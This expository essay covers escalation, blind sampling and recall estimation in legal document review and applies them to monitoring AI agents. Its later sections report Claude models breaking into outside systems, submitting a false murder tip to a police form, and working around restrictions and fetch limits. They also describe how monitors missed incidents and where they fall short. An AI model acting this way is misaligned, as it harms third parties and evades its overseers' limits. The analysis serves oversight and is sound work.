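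A reviewer's doubt is a less dependable trigger for escalation. The reviewer who rejected the email about shredding until 11am presumably saw nothing difficult in it. Reviewers may also not raise their doubts if asking slows them down, and raters whose software times every task have a strong reason to guess. A manager can pause the timer when someone escalates an item, and can count how often each person escalates, since a reviewer who has no questions in 5,000 documents is probably guessing at some of them.

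Reviewers can record a tentative answer before they pass an item up. The senior reviewer shouldn't see that answer, since it could sway the decision. If the two answers match 95 per cent of the time, the reviewers could handle most of those cases themselves. If they match only half the time, the protocol probably needs a new rule.

Escalating items when reviewers disagree takes more work, because two people have to read the same item before anyone knows whether to send it up. It can also create a lot of work for senior staff, especially if reviewers disagree as often as some of the Irish barristers did.

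### What appeals changed in the TREC trials

Escalation changed nearly 6 per cent of the judgements in the 2008 TREC mock lawsuits. The competing teams appealed 966 of the 13,339 judgements, or about 7 per cent, to the topic authorities and won about 80 per cent of those appeals. The authorities therefore changed roughly 770 decisions.

The 80 per cent success rate covers only the decisions that the teams chose to dispute, so it doesn't show how often the reviewers were wrong overall. The teams could also argue their case unopposed, which probably raised the rate. The high rate may even mean that the teams appealed too seldom, because a team that disputes only near-certain mistakes will win most of its appeals but leave many probable mistakes unchallenged. A manager whose senior staff reverse 80 per cent of escalated decisions should consider encouraging people to escalate more.

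Changing a small share of decisions can greatly alter the measured result. Cormack and Grossman report in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* that the best entries on four of the 2009 requests had an estimated recall of less than 20 per cent before appeals and about 80 per cent afterwards. Other researchers blamed biased reviewers, but Cormack and Grossman argue that ordinary mistakes are enough to explain the increase.

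For example, suppose a collection has 2,500 relevant documents and 700,000 irrelevant ones, and a team finds 2,000 of the relevant documents, for a true recall of 80 per cent. The reviewers who write the answer key recognise 70 per cent of the relevant documents and wrongly mark 0.8 per cent of the irrelevant ones as relevant. Their key lists 7,350 documents as relevant, 1,750 correctly and 5,600 wrongly. The team found 1,400 of those 7,350, so its recall appears to be 19 per cent.

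If appeals correct every mistake on which the team and the reviewers disagree, the 5,600 false entries disappear and the team gets credit for all 2,000 of its documents. The key still contains 350 relevant documents that the team missed, so the team's measured recall is 2,000 out of 2,350, or 85 per cent. That is slightly too high, because neither the team nor the reviewers recognised another 150 relevant documents, so nobody appealed them.

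### Choosing which decisions to re-check

In a lawsuit, no rival team points out a reviewer's mistakes before the documents go out. The firm could have a second person read every document and a third settle the disagreements. For 100,000 documents, at the 25 per cent disagreement rate typical of these studies, this would add 125,000 readings: 100,000 by the second reader and 25,000 by the third.

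Cormack and Grossman tested a much cheaper method in 2017. Software ranks the documents by how likely they are to be relevant, and a reviewer judges them starting from the top. The software learns from each decision and updates the ranking. The reviewer finds many relevant documents at first and fewer later, so a graph of relevant documents found against documents read climbs steeply and then flattens. The bend is called the *knee*, and the reviewer continues well past it to find relevant documents ranked lower.

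The method also uses the knee to get a second opinion on every document, treating everything before it as judged relevant by the software and everything after it as judged irrelevant. A second person then reviews only the documents on which the software's judgment and the reviewer's differ, which are those before the knee that the reviewer rejected and those after it that the reviewer accepted. The second person's decision is final.

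Cormack and Grossman simulated this with 49 search topics and 567,528 documents, using judgements that professional assessors, most of them former intelligence analysts, had made for TREC in the 1990s. Two assessors took turns as the reviewer and the second person, and a third person's judgements served as the answer key. The averages were:

| Method | Recall | Precision | Documents judged |
|---|---|---|---|
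| One person reads everything | 57% | 69% | 567,528 |
| One person reads what the software selects | 55% | 81% | 22,911 |
| The same, with a second opinion on disagreements | 64% | 82% | 23,662 |

The second opinions raised recall by nine percentage points and required only 751 extra judgements per topic, about 3 per cent more reading.

The second reviewer didn't need to be better than the first. If the second reviewer is right 70 per cent of the time, about 70 per cent of the decisions they replace will end up correct. That is a clear gain if only half of the original decisions were right, but a serious loss if 95 per cent were. The method works because it sends up decisions that are unusually likely to be wrong. A manager who sends random decisions to an equally fallible colleague and always accepts the colleague's answer gains nothing.

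In a second test, the first reviewer was also the senior expert. Roger Christman, Virginia's senior state records archivist, had sorted 401,960 emails from the administration of former governor Tim Kaine. He had decided which emails a legal order about the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting covered, which others were worth archiving, and which of those the public should not see. More than two years later he judged 2,798 of them again without seeing his earlier decisions, then made a third judgment on the 901 where his first two differed. Of the emails he said yes to in at least one of his first two readings, he said yes both times to between 60 and 81 per cent, depending on the question.

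| Question | Archivist alone: recall / precision | Emails judged | With software and second opinion: recall / precision | Emails judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the legal order | 97% / 91% | 401,960 | 96% / 96% | 40,522 |
| Worth archiving | 89% / 84% | 381,819 | 90% / 89% | 332,410 |
| Restricted | 98% / 75% | 146,594 | 95% / 80% | 38,048 |

Precision rose by about five points on each question, and the average change in recall was too small to distinguish from chance. The method cut reading by about 90 per cent on the legal order but only 13 per cent on archiving, where a large share of the emails qualified and the archivist would have had to look at most of them anyway.

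Both tests were simulations built from old judgements, so they don't show how a tired reviewer would react to the software's ranking. Cormack and Grossman also developed the software. In the email test, they counted a decision as correct if the archivist had made it twice, so any mistake he repeated counted as correct. The reduction in second opinions is still convincing, because the answer key in the first test came from someone who took no part in the simulated review.

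An AI company could use the same idea with a monitor that scores agents' actions for risk. The company would send senior reviewers the high-scoring actions that an overseer approved and the low-scoring ones that an overseer blocked. This helps only if the monitor and the overseer tend to make different mistakes. An overseer who can see the score while deciding may follow it, leaving few disagreements to send up.

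### What the second tier never sees

Suppose an AI system takes 100,000 actions, of which 1,000 are harmful. First-tier overseers catch 80 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the harmless ones. A more expert second tier looks at everything they flag and is right 95 per cent of the time.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
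| Sent to the second tier | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Confirmed as harmful | 760 | about 248 | about 1,008 |

The second tier is good at removing false alarms. Only 14 per cent of the actions it receives are harmful, compared with 75 per cent of those it confirms. But 240 harmful actions get through, and 200 of them never reach the second tier. Second-tier reviewers who made no mistakes would catch only the other 40.

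Adding a third tier makes this worse. If it is also right 95 per cent of the time and reviews only confirmed cases, it will cut the false alarms from 248 to about 12, but it will also dismiss 38 more harmful actions. An extra tier that can only dismiss cases can't improve recall, but it is useful when the next step is drastic, such as calling the police.

To catch more harmful actions, the company has to send up more cases. Suppose the first tier becomes more cautious and catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions, but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The second tier then receives 10,800 actions and confirms 855 harmful ones. That is 95 more harmful actions than before and 5,050 more checks, or about 53 extra checks for each additional harmful action found. Whether that is worth the money depends on how bad the harm is, and a company should decide this deliberately instead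 of leaving it to each overseer's caution.

Senior reviewers can also run out of time. At three minutes each, 5,750 cases take about 290 hours, more than seven people can do in a 40-hour week. If the senior reviewers can handle only 4,000 and take them in no particular order, about 240 harmful actions will still be waiting at the end of the week. Ranking the queue by likely severity would help, as would a rule for what happens to an action while it waits. A law firm, for example, doesn't hand over a possibly privileged email until the privilege team has cleared it, even if that holds up a batch.

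### From a chatbot's filter to the police

AI companies use a similar chain of reviewers for conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI said that when a ChatGPT user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, software sends the conversation to a small team trained on the company's policies, who can close the account. If the team judges that others face an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may tell the police. At the time, it did not report people who were a danger only to themselves, to protect their privacy.

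In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a Canadian user over conversations about violence. Staff reviewed the account and closed it. The company considered telling the police but did not, because it decided that the conversations did not show credible or imminent planning. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then loosened its criteria for telling the police and said it would have reported the account under the new ones.

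Better detection would not have changed that decision, because the case had already reached people with the authority to act, and they applied a threshold that ruled it out. A high threshold limits false reports. Suppose software flags 10,000 users for talking about violence and ten of them are planning an attack. Reviewers who are right 95 per cent of the time would report nine or ten of the attackers to the police, along with about 500 people who were planning nothing. A company has to decide how many false reports it will accept for each real one, preferably before a case arrives. It should also keep a list of cases that came close to the threshold and review them again if the user returns.

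### Searching agents' records

AI agents produce far more material than people could read. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The tests were meant to be simulations with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models online.

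Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, and found three incidents. The AI agent it had used to search for transcripts in which Claude might have been online had missed some. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, staff came across the missing set, which contained a fourth incident from January. No one had looked at the record of that incident for about seven months, so better reviewers at the next stage could not have helped.

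The company then widened the search:

| Stage | Transcripts | Method |
|---|---|---|
| First | about 481 million | Scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses |
| Second | 9.2 million | Claude reads each flagged transcript |
| Result | 4 incidents | The same four that Anthropic already knew about |

The first stage sent up about 2 per cent of the transcripts. A person spending one minute on each would have needed more than 150,000 hours, or about 77 years of full-time work, so Anthropic used a model for the second stage.

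The search of 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious as the four. That is reassuring, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the search might suggest. The four known incidents worked somewhat like gold items, and catching all four is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 47 per cent (0.47⁴ is about 5 per cent). The people who designed the search also knew what those incidents looked like, so an unfamiliar kind of incident could have been harder to find.

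According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has also built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into types, to watch its tests in real time. Unlike a search of old transcripts, it can stop an action before it happens. It looks for a model that is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly getting online. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, who can take time over the decision because the action has already been blocked. A false alarm interrupts only one test, so Anthropic can make the classifier sensitive, whereas stopping a paying customer's work in the same way would do more harm.

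### The false murder tip

A less dramatic action can also harm people outside the company. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was having a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page had a form for sending Philadelphia police tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled it in and submitted it. The tip read, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model left the name and contact fields empty.

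Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them, so no detective had spent time on it. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days, closer to three months.

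Anthropic published its account two days after telling the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

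The company said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins. Some involved federal, state and local government websites, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company said it was changing Claude's training to make this less likely.

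A category trigger would suit this kind of mistake. Deciding whether a tip is false takes judgement, but a simple program can recognise that an agent is about to submit a form to a police website. A rule could hold every police form until a person has read it, however harmless the text looks. These forms are presumably a tiny share of what agents do, so reviewers would have little extra work. Someone would have to write the rule in advance, though, and a team preparing for hacking might not think to cover a murder tip line.

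The website's first tier kept the false tip from detectives by labeling it spam, but it could also hide a real one. A real witness might leave the name and contact fields empty too. If the site marks that message as spam and nobody checks the spam folder, the police will never see it. They found Claude's message only because someone told them to look.

The delay is a reason to time every step in an escalation process. A manager can record when an incident happened, when software or a person first noticed it, when somebody with authority confirmed it and when the company told those affected. If most of the 81 days passed before anyone noticed the incident, the company needs better monitoring. If staff noticed quickly but took weeks to decide what to do, it needs a deadline and a named person who can contact the police without waiting for a full report.

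### Approving by habit

Many AI agents ask their user for permission before they run a command or change a file. The user then acts as the second-tier reviewer, often dozens of times a day and without having chosen the job. Anthropic has reported that people using Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 per cent of these requests.

That figure alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most requests are probably harmless. But a user who reads every request and refuses the worst 7 per cent has the same approval rate as one who refuses 7 per cent at random, and the second user lets through 93 per cent of the harmful ones. To tell them apart, a company would have to slip in test requests that anyone paying attention should refuse but that do no harm if approved.

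Users are likely to approve some requests out of habit. If a user sees 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful one comes up about once in a working week. People searching for rare targets often miss them, as radiologists and baggage screeners do. The user also wants the task finished, and refusing a request means stopping to explain what the agent should do instead.

Anthropic's study of Claude Code use suggests that people change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users let it work without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Some of them seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble, which could be better oversight than saying yes automatically.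 The interruption rate doesn't measure how much trouble users catch, since they may stop an agent because it is slow or has misunderstood the task.

Law firms avoid this problem by sending the privilege team only documents that might be privileged. If Verizon's privilege lawyers had needed to approve each of the 1.6 million documents in its review, they would probably have started approving them without careful reading too. An AI company can likewise ask for approval only when an action is hard to undo, such as deleting data, spending money or sending a message to a stranger. It can also keep each of these actions blocked until someone gives a reason for allowing it. A distracted overseer will then delay some harmless work, but if one click were enough, the same overseer might approve another false tip to the police.

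## Testing the finished review with a blind sample

Once reviewers finish the last batch, the company's lawyers have to decide whether they can stop. Batch audits and escalation correct individual decisions, but they don't measure what share of the responsive documents the review found. The other side wants that figure too, and has little reason to trust the company's own estimate. Some American courts have therefore ordered a test at the end of the review, in which an expert rereads a random sample of documents without knowing how anyone marked them.

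### The Broiler Chicken order

In September 2016 a food distributor sued more than a dozen large poultry producers, accusing them of limiting the supply of chickens raised for meat to keep prices high. According to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost*, the case grew to cover nearly 30 defendants and almost a decade of conduct. In October 2017 the judge appointed Maura Grossman, whose studies of reviewer error come up throughout this subject, as special master, an outside expert who settles disputes for the court. The test she drew up is part of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018).

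The test is the same size whether people read every document or software chose which ones they read. The lawyers divide the collection according to what happened to each document, then draw 3,000 documents at random:

| Group | Sample if software helped | Sample if people read everything |
|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 500 | 500 |
| Marked not responsive by a person | 500 | 2,500 |
| Set aside by software, so nobody read it | 2,000 | – |

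They mix the 3,000 documents together and remove every sign of which group each one came from and how anyone marked it. A lawyer who knows the case, and who may have worked on the original review, then judges them all.

To explain the need for a blind check, *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) compares checkers who can see the earlier decisions to Clever Hans, a performing horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from people who knew the answer. Mixing the groups of documents also makes it harder for an expert to favour the company, because the expert can't tell which documents would count as misses.

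The company gives the other side and the special master a table of the expert's decisions, the recall estimate, and a copy of every non-privileged responsive document in the sample that the review had missed. The two sides then discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If the rejected documents still include a substantial number of responsive ones that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the review continues and the company repeats the test as needed. If the sides can't agree, the special master decides, and either side can ask the judge to review that decision.

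The other side doesn't receive the documents that the expert marked "not responsive", so it can't check whether the expert, who works for the company, read the request too narrowly.

### Working out recall and its margin of error

Suppose people have reviewed a million documents without help from software, and the expert's decisions come out like this:

| Reviewers' decision | Documents | Sampled | Expert says responsive | Estimated responsive documents |
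|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 100,000 | 500 | 400 (80%) | 80,000 |
| Not responsive | 900,000 | 2,500 | 75 (3%) | 27,000 |

The review found about 80,000 responsive documents and missed about 27,000:

Recall = 80,000 / (80,000 + 27,000) ≈ 75%

If software had set some documents aside, the company would use the same method to estimate how many of them were responsive and add that number to the misses.

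Another random sample would have given a slightly different answer. The Illinois order doesn't ask for a margin of error, but The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, guidelines from a policy non-profit and an engineers' association, gives a formula. It starts with the standard error of each estimate, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample. For a group of N documents, of which a share p of the n sampled are responsive, the standard error is N√(p(1 − p)/n):

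- found: 100,000 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1,790
- missed: 900,000 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 2,500) ≈ 3,070

Writing F and M for the numbers found and missed, and s for their standard errors, the 95 per cent margin of error for recall is:

1.96 × √(F² × s_M² + M² × s_F²) / (F + M)² ≈ 0.043

Recall is therefore about 75 per cent, plus or minus 4.3 percentage points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of missed documents. Doubling the sample of 500 would barely change the margin, but doubling the sample of 2,500 would reduce it to about 3.1 points.

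Two years later, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia reused the test in an antitrust case brought by peanut farmers and added a target for the margin. Under the court's *Validation Protocol Order* (2020), the expert first judges 300 documents marked responsive. The company then chooses a sample of up to 2,500 rejected documents, large enough to keep the margin within 3 points if that limit allows. The order cites Webber's *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), the source of the formula above, for guidance on calculating the margin. The million-document review would need a sample of about 5,600 to meet the target, so the 2,500 limit would apply and the margin would be about 4.3 points.

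The problem is worse when responsive documents are rare. The Future Society/IEEE recommend sampling 2,230 rejected documents if at least 10 per cent of the collection is responsive, but 12,050 if less than 1 per cent is responsive. Even with the larger sample, they aim for a margin of 10 points or less for only half of the possible results they consider.

The margin also leaves out the expert's own mistakes. If the expert had marked 50 of the 2,500 rejected documents as responsive instead of 75, the estimate of missed documents would fall to 18,000 and recall would rise to 82 per cent. An expert who could see the earlier decisions might arrive at 50 by going along with a third of the reviewers' mistakes. But 50 might also be the correct number, if the expert had wrongly marked 25 irrelevant documents as responsive, an error rate of only 1 per cent.

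The expert can catch such slips by looking again at every disagreement, this time with the original decision visible. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), recommend this second pass and a log of every change. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software. The second pass may correct real errors, but it also lets the expert explain away embarrassing ones. A company that uses it should publish recall from both passes.

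### Why a 3 per cent elusion rate misleads

The *elusion rate* is the share of rejected documents that are in fact responsive. In the example, the review missed a quarter of the responsive documents, but the elusion rate is only 3 per cent, so the company could truthfully report that 97 per cent of its rejections were correct. Like the overturn rate on "not responsive" decisions, the elusion rate looks small because the pile of rejected documents is so large.

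The same elusion rate can describe a very good review or a very bad one. Each of these reviews rejected 900,000 documents:

| Responsive documents found | Responsive documents missed | Elusion rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 27,000 | 3% | 92% |
| 80,000 | 27,000 | 3% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 27,000 | 3% | 27% |

Much lower elusion rates can mislead too. In an invented example from The Future Society/IEEE, keyword searches exclude 1.9 million documents, and a sample of 6,000 of those contains six responsive ones. The elusion rate is 0.1 per cent, but that amounts to about 1,900 missed documents. The searches find only about 5,000 responsive documents, so recall is about 72 per cent.

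A judge seems to have made this mistake in 2013, in a case about hip implants made by Biomet. The company had used keyword searches to narrow its collection, and a sample suggested that between 0.55 and 1.33 per cent of the excluded documents were responsive. The judge concluded that searching further would turn up "a comparatively modest number" of documents. The Future Society/IEEE calculate that the number was between 85,800 and 207,480, out of 267,150 to 481,650 responsive documents in the whole collection. They blame the way Biomet presented the result, as a percentage rather than a number of documents.

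### Why 70 to 80 per cent can be enough

Under the Illinois order, a recall estimate of about 70 to 80 per cent is consistent with an adequate review but doesn't prove it, and a somewhat lower estimate doesn't prove that the review was inadequate. The Virginia court kept this wording.

A review that misses a quarter of what it was looking for may be better than it sounds, because the expert's judgement used to score it is an imperfect standard. Voorhees's figure is that even a second expert would score only about 65 per cent for recall and precision against the first. Grossman and Cormack think that using the majority view of three experts might raise both to about 75 per cent. A target of 95 per cent would therefore require reviewers to agree with the expert far more closely than another expert would.

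Reaching 75 per cent recall is difficult but realistic. The Future Society/IEEE count 53 entries in the main TREC mock-lawsuit exercises from 2008 to 2010, seven of which reached that level. In a 2015 TREC exercise, 21 of the teams' 34 best results averaged at least 75 per cent recall with at least 50 per cent precision. The guidelines suggest 75 per cent as a starting target because teams can achieve it and documents repeat one another. If five people received the same email about cutting production, a review that finds three copies has lost no information.

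Recall alone can't show whether the lawyers can stop searching, because it gives every document equal weight. Suppose the 75 missed documents in the sample are all copies of an industry newsletter that the company has already handed over. The other side has lost little, even though recall is only 75 per cent. But if one missed document is a message in which two producers agree to cut supply, the lawyers have a good reason to keep searching, even if recall is 85 per cent. Each sampled document represents 360 documents in the rejected pile (900,000 / 2,500), so there may be more messages like it, though one document is too little evidence to estimate how many.

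Courts have been reluctant to set a fixed minimum for recall. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2024 order, in a case about sexual assaults on Uber passengers, that required the parties to disclose recall but set no minimum. They argue that the right level depends on the stakes and the cost of further searching.

Grossman and Cormack are more sceptical of this kind of test than the order might suggest. They think samples of this size can give only a coarse estimate of recall, which "may identify a major failure, but cannot guarantee success". In their view, scientists developed recall to compare search methods under controlled conditions, not to decide when a particular review should stop. Grossman's order is consistent with this, since it has the two sides look at the missed documents as well as the recall estimate.

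### Documents that never reached the reviewers

Under the order, recall is measured only among the documents that reached the review, on the assumption that the two sides have already settled whether that collection is complete. But companies often use keyword searches to exclude documents before the review starts. If the searches in the million-document example had captured 70 per cent of the responsive documents, the searches and the review together would have found about 52 per cent of them (0.70 × 0.75).

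In an example from Grossman and Cormack, keyword searches find 70 per cent of the responsive documents, software finds 80 per cent of those, and reviewers recognise 75 per cent of those the software passes on. Together, the three stages find only 42 per cent of the responsive documents. Grossman and Cormack complain that vendors often report the software's recall alone. In a 2021 case over the price of diisocyanates, chemicals used to make polyurethane, a court required an estimate that covered both the keyword searches and the software.

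Review done entirely by people is the oldest method and has the least evidence behind it, because its results may never be tested. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend sampling those results too, but report that this is "rarely done in practice".

### Sampling what an AI monitor missed

An AI company can apply the same design to the conversations or agent actions it monitors. It would sample what reviewers confirmed as harmful, what software flagged but a person cleared, and what no person read. An expert in the company's policies would judge the mixed sample without seeing the flags.

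Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations in a month. Software flags 20,000, and reviewers confirm 2,000 of those as harmful. The company samples 3,000 conversations in the proportions of the Illinois order:

| Group | Conversations | Sampled | Expert says harmful | Estimated harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as harmful | 2,000 | 500 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Flagged, then cleared | 18,000 | 500 | 25 | 900 |
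| Never read by a person | 9,980,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 9,980 |

If the company checked only the flagged conversations, it would conclude that its reviewers had caught 1,600 of 2,500 harmful ones, or 64 per cent. Including the unread conversations reduces recall to about 13 per cent.

The 13 per cent estimate depends almost entirely on two conversations. Because there are only two, the number of harmful conversations among the unread ones could be anywhere from about 1,200 to 36,000, and recall could be anywhere from 4 to 43 per cent. The company has learned that its monitoring misses more than half of the harmful conversations, but it still has only a rough estimate of how many it misses.

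The expert's mistakes also matter more here. If the expert wrongly marks one harmless conversation in 1,000 as harmful, a sample of 2,000 will contain about two such mistakes, enough to produce this result even if the monitoring missed nothing. A second expert should therefore judge any unread conversation that the first marks as harmful. These conversations should be mixed with harmless ones so that the second expert can't guess the first expert's answer.

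### When serious events are very rare

Random sampling fails for the most serious events. Suppose only 100 of the 10 million conversations involve a user getting real help with a deadly weapon. A random sample of 2,500 has about a 2.5 per cent chance of including any of them. The sample will almost certainly be clean, but by the rule of three, a clean sample of that size rules out only rates above about 0.12 per cent, or 12,000 events, which is 120 times the true number.

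The company would need to sample about 300,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 100. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take one person more than seven years of full-time work.

The company can do better by sampling more heavily where it expects more harmful conversations, which is called *risk-weighted sampling*. It divides the conversations into groups by risk and draws a separate random sample from each. To estimate the total number of harmful conversations, it multiplies the share found in each sample by the size of the group and adds up the results. The Future Society/IEEE use the same method to combine samples when a company hands over documents in stages during a lawsuit.

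Suppose a risk score puts 100,000 of the conversations in a high-risk group, which contains 80 of the 100 serious events. The company reads 5,000 conversations from that group, or one in 20, and can expect to find about four serious events. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 80 for the group. A random sample of 5,000 from the whole month would probably have contained none.

Four events is still a small count, so the true number in the high-risk group could be anywhere from about 20 to 200. The uncertainty is greater in the low-risk group. If the company reads another 5,000 of those 9.9 million conversations and finds nothing, it has ruled out only a total above about 5,900 events. Risk-weighted sampling works well for finding more of the harm a company already knows how to look for, but it does little to rule out harm that the risk score misses.

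Anthropic's internal monitoring uses unequal sampling of this kind. Its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes two AI monitors that read the work of agents its staff used. The first reads all the written reasoning from the most common agent tools, for most employees, and 5 per cent of the reasoning from other sessions that use tools. The second also reads the instructions the agent received. It covers everything the first monitor flags, a quarter of the exchanges in which the common tools take an action, and 0.2 per cent of other tool use. An exchange found only through the 0.2 per cent sample would represent about 500 like it.

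### Planting test cases

When harmful transcripts are rare, a company can also write realistic ones, mix them into ordinary traffic and count how many reach a person who recognises them. Managers use gold items in the same way to score individual overseers, but this test covers the whole chain of software and people.

The chain needs testing as a whole because losses compound from stage to stage, as they do in document review. Suppose the software monitors 90 per cent of the traffic and flags 90 per cent of the harmful transcripts in it. A second filter keeps 80 per cent of those, and the human reviewer recognises 90 per cent of what is left. Each rate looks high on its own, but together the stages catch only 58 per cent of the harmful transcripts.

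Anthropic ran a small version of this test on the second stage of its monitoring, a filter that discards about 95 per cent of what one of the AI monitors flags and summarises the most worrying cases for researchers. Staff added five transcripts from an internal exercise, in which people had written examples of misconduct, to a day's traffic. The filter passed on four. That is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 28 to 99 per cent, so Anthropic would need many more planted cases to know how good the filter is. Anthropic also changes the filter regularly without measuring how each change affects recall, so the result may already be out of date.

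The company also found some real misses. Mythos Preview had twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second stage didn't pass them on, probably because Anthropic had designed it to look for more dangerous behaviour.

If planted cases are as hard to catch as real ones, a company can use them to estimate how much it misses. Suppose it plants 100 and catches 80, and also confirms 40 real incidents in the same period. An 80 per cent catch rate implies about 50 real incidents, of which it missed about ten. But if real incidents are harder to spot and the company catches only 40 per cent of them, there were about 100 real incidents, and it missed about 60.

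Real cases may be harder to catch than artificial ones. An updated version of one of Anthropic's monitors flagged all of a set of artificial transcripts that showed dangerous or scheming behaviour. But it flagged only five of seven real internal transcripts that staff had selected because the model had been reckless or created a security risk. Seven transcripts are too few to measure the difference, but the two misses are a good reason not to rely on the perfect score.

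People can also plant only the kinds of misconduct they have thought of. Anthropic (2026) studied the break-ins during cybersecurity tests and checked whether some newer monitors would have caught them. The monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour. Before the incident, few people would have thought to plant a transcript in which the model sincerely seemed to believe it was in a simulation.

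A company can reduce this problem by asking people who didn't build the monitor to write the test cases and by adding disguised versions of real incidents. It should also keep taking some random samples, which can turn up something nobody expected.

### What AI developers publish

No developer appears to publish an estimate of how many serious events its monitoring misses in real use. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents and said it could not yet confidently measure how often the system misses misconduct in open-ended real traffic, according to IT Brief UK.

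OpenAI reports that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal agent activity goes unmonitored (*OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*). But a monitor can read every action and still fail to recognise the harmful ones, just as a contract reviewer can open every email and miss the responsive ones.

The company also found that its monitor had flagged every case that employees independently reported. A reader pointed out in a LessWrong discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents* that this tests the monitor only against what employees had noticed. Employees are most likely to report misconduct that is easy to see, which may also be easy for a monitor to catch.

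Anthropic has published more detail, including the detection rates on test transcripts. Its researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and testing, some chosen at random, and didn't see many important misses by the AI models that score them. This is the closest the company comes to an elusion test, but it doesn't say how many transcripts were chosen at random or how many misses the researchers found. Even if 1,000 random transcripts contained no misses, that would rule out only a miss rate above about 0.3 per cent.

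A developer would need a complete list of real use to sample from before it could publish a figure for that use. In 2026, Anthropic found a large gap in its own safeguards. The filters that stop its models from helping to build biological weapons didn't run on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A sample drawn from the filters' own records would have left out all of those chats.

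Anthropic also had yet to monitor all employees, or all use of its sensitive computer clusters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog rud.is. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents. To find any remaining gaps, it could draw the sample from billing or server records, which should list every conversation, monitored or not.

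## Giving the first pass to software

Many legal teams now have software sort documents instead of paying people to open every one. People train or instruct the software, judge the documents it can't classify and audit samples of the rest. Lawyers call this *technology-assisted review*, and American courts have accepted it since 2012. AI developers are making a similar change by having AI models score other models' answers.

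### How the software sorts documents

The oldest method is *simple learning*. Reviewers judge a training set, and the software looks for language patterns that separate the responsive documents from the others. Experts also judge a random *control set*, which the team keeps out of the training. The team adds training documents until the software predicts the experts' decisions well enough. People then read every document that scores above a cut-off. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that a team can spoil the control set by using it to choose which documents to add to the training. The software is then partly tuned to the control set, so the team needs a fresh random sample to measure its accuracy.

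Cormack and Grossman used *continuous learning* in their 2017 tests of second opinions. In this method, the software re-ranks the unread documents as reviewers make decisions, with no separate training stage. If a reviewer marks our sales manager's email about the discount scheme as responsive, other emails about the scheme move up the queue. Reviewers stop when new relevant documents become scarce.

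This method can miss a whole subject, because the software learns only from documents that somebody has read. If one office used a nickname for the scheme and nobody has opened its emails, those emails may stay at the bottom of the ranking. To reduce this risk, better tools add some random documents to the queue. Ahmadia and colleagues also advise sampling the low-ranked documents during the review and checking the unread documents at the end.

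A *language model*, the kind of AI behind chatbots, needs instructions instead of a training set. Lawyers describe what counts as responsive, and the model applies the description to each document, often giving a reason and citing a passage. *Beyond the Bar* (Omrani et al., 2024), an early test on a live case, compared these instructions to the written protocol that contract reviewers receive.

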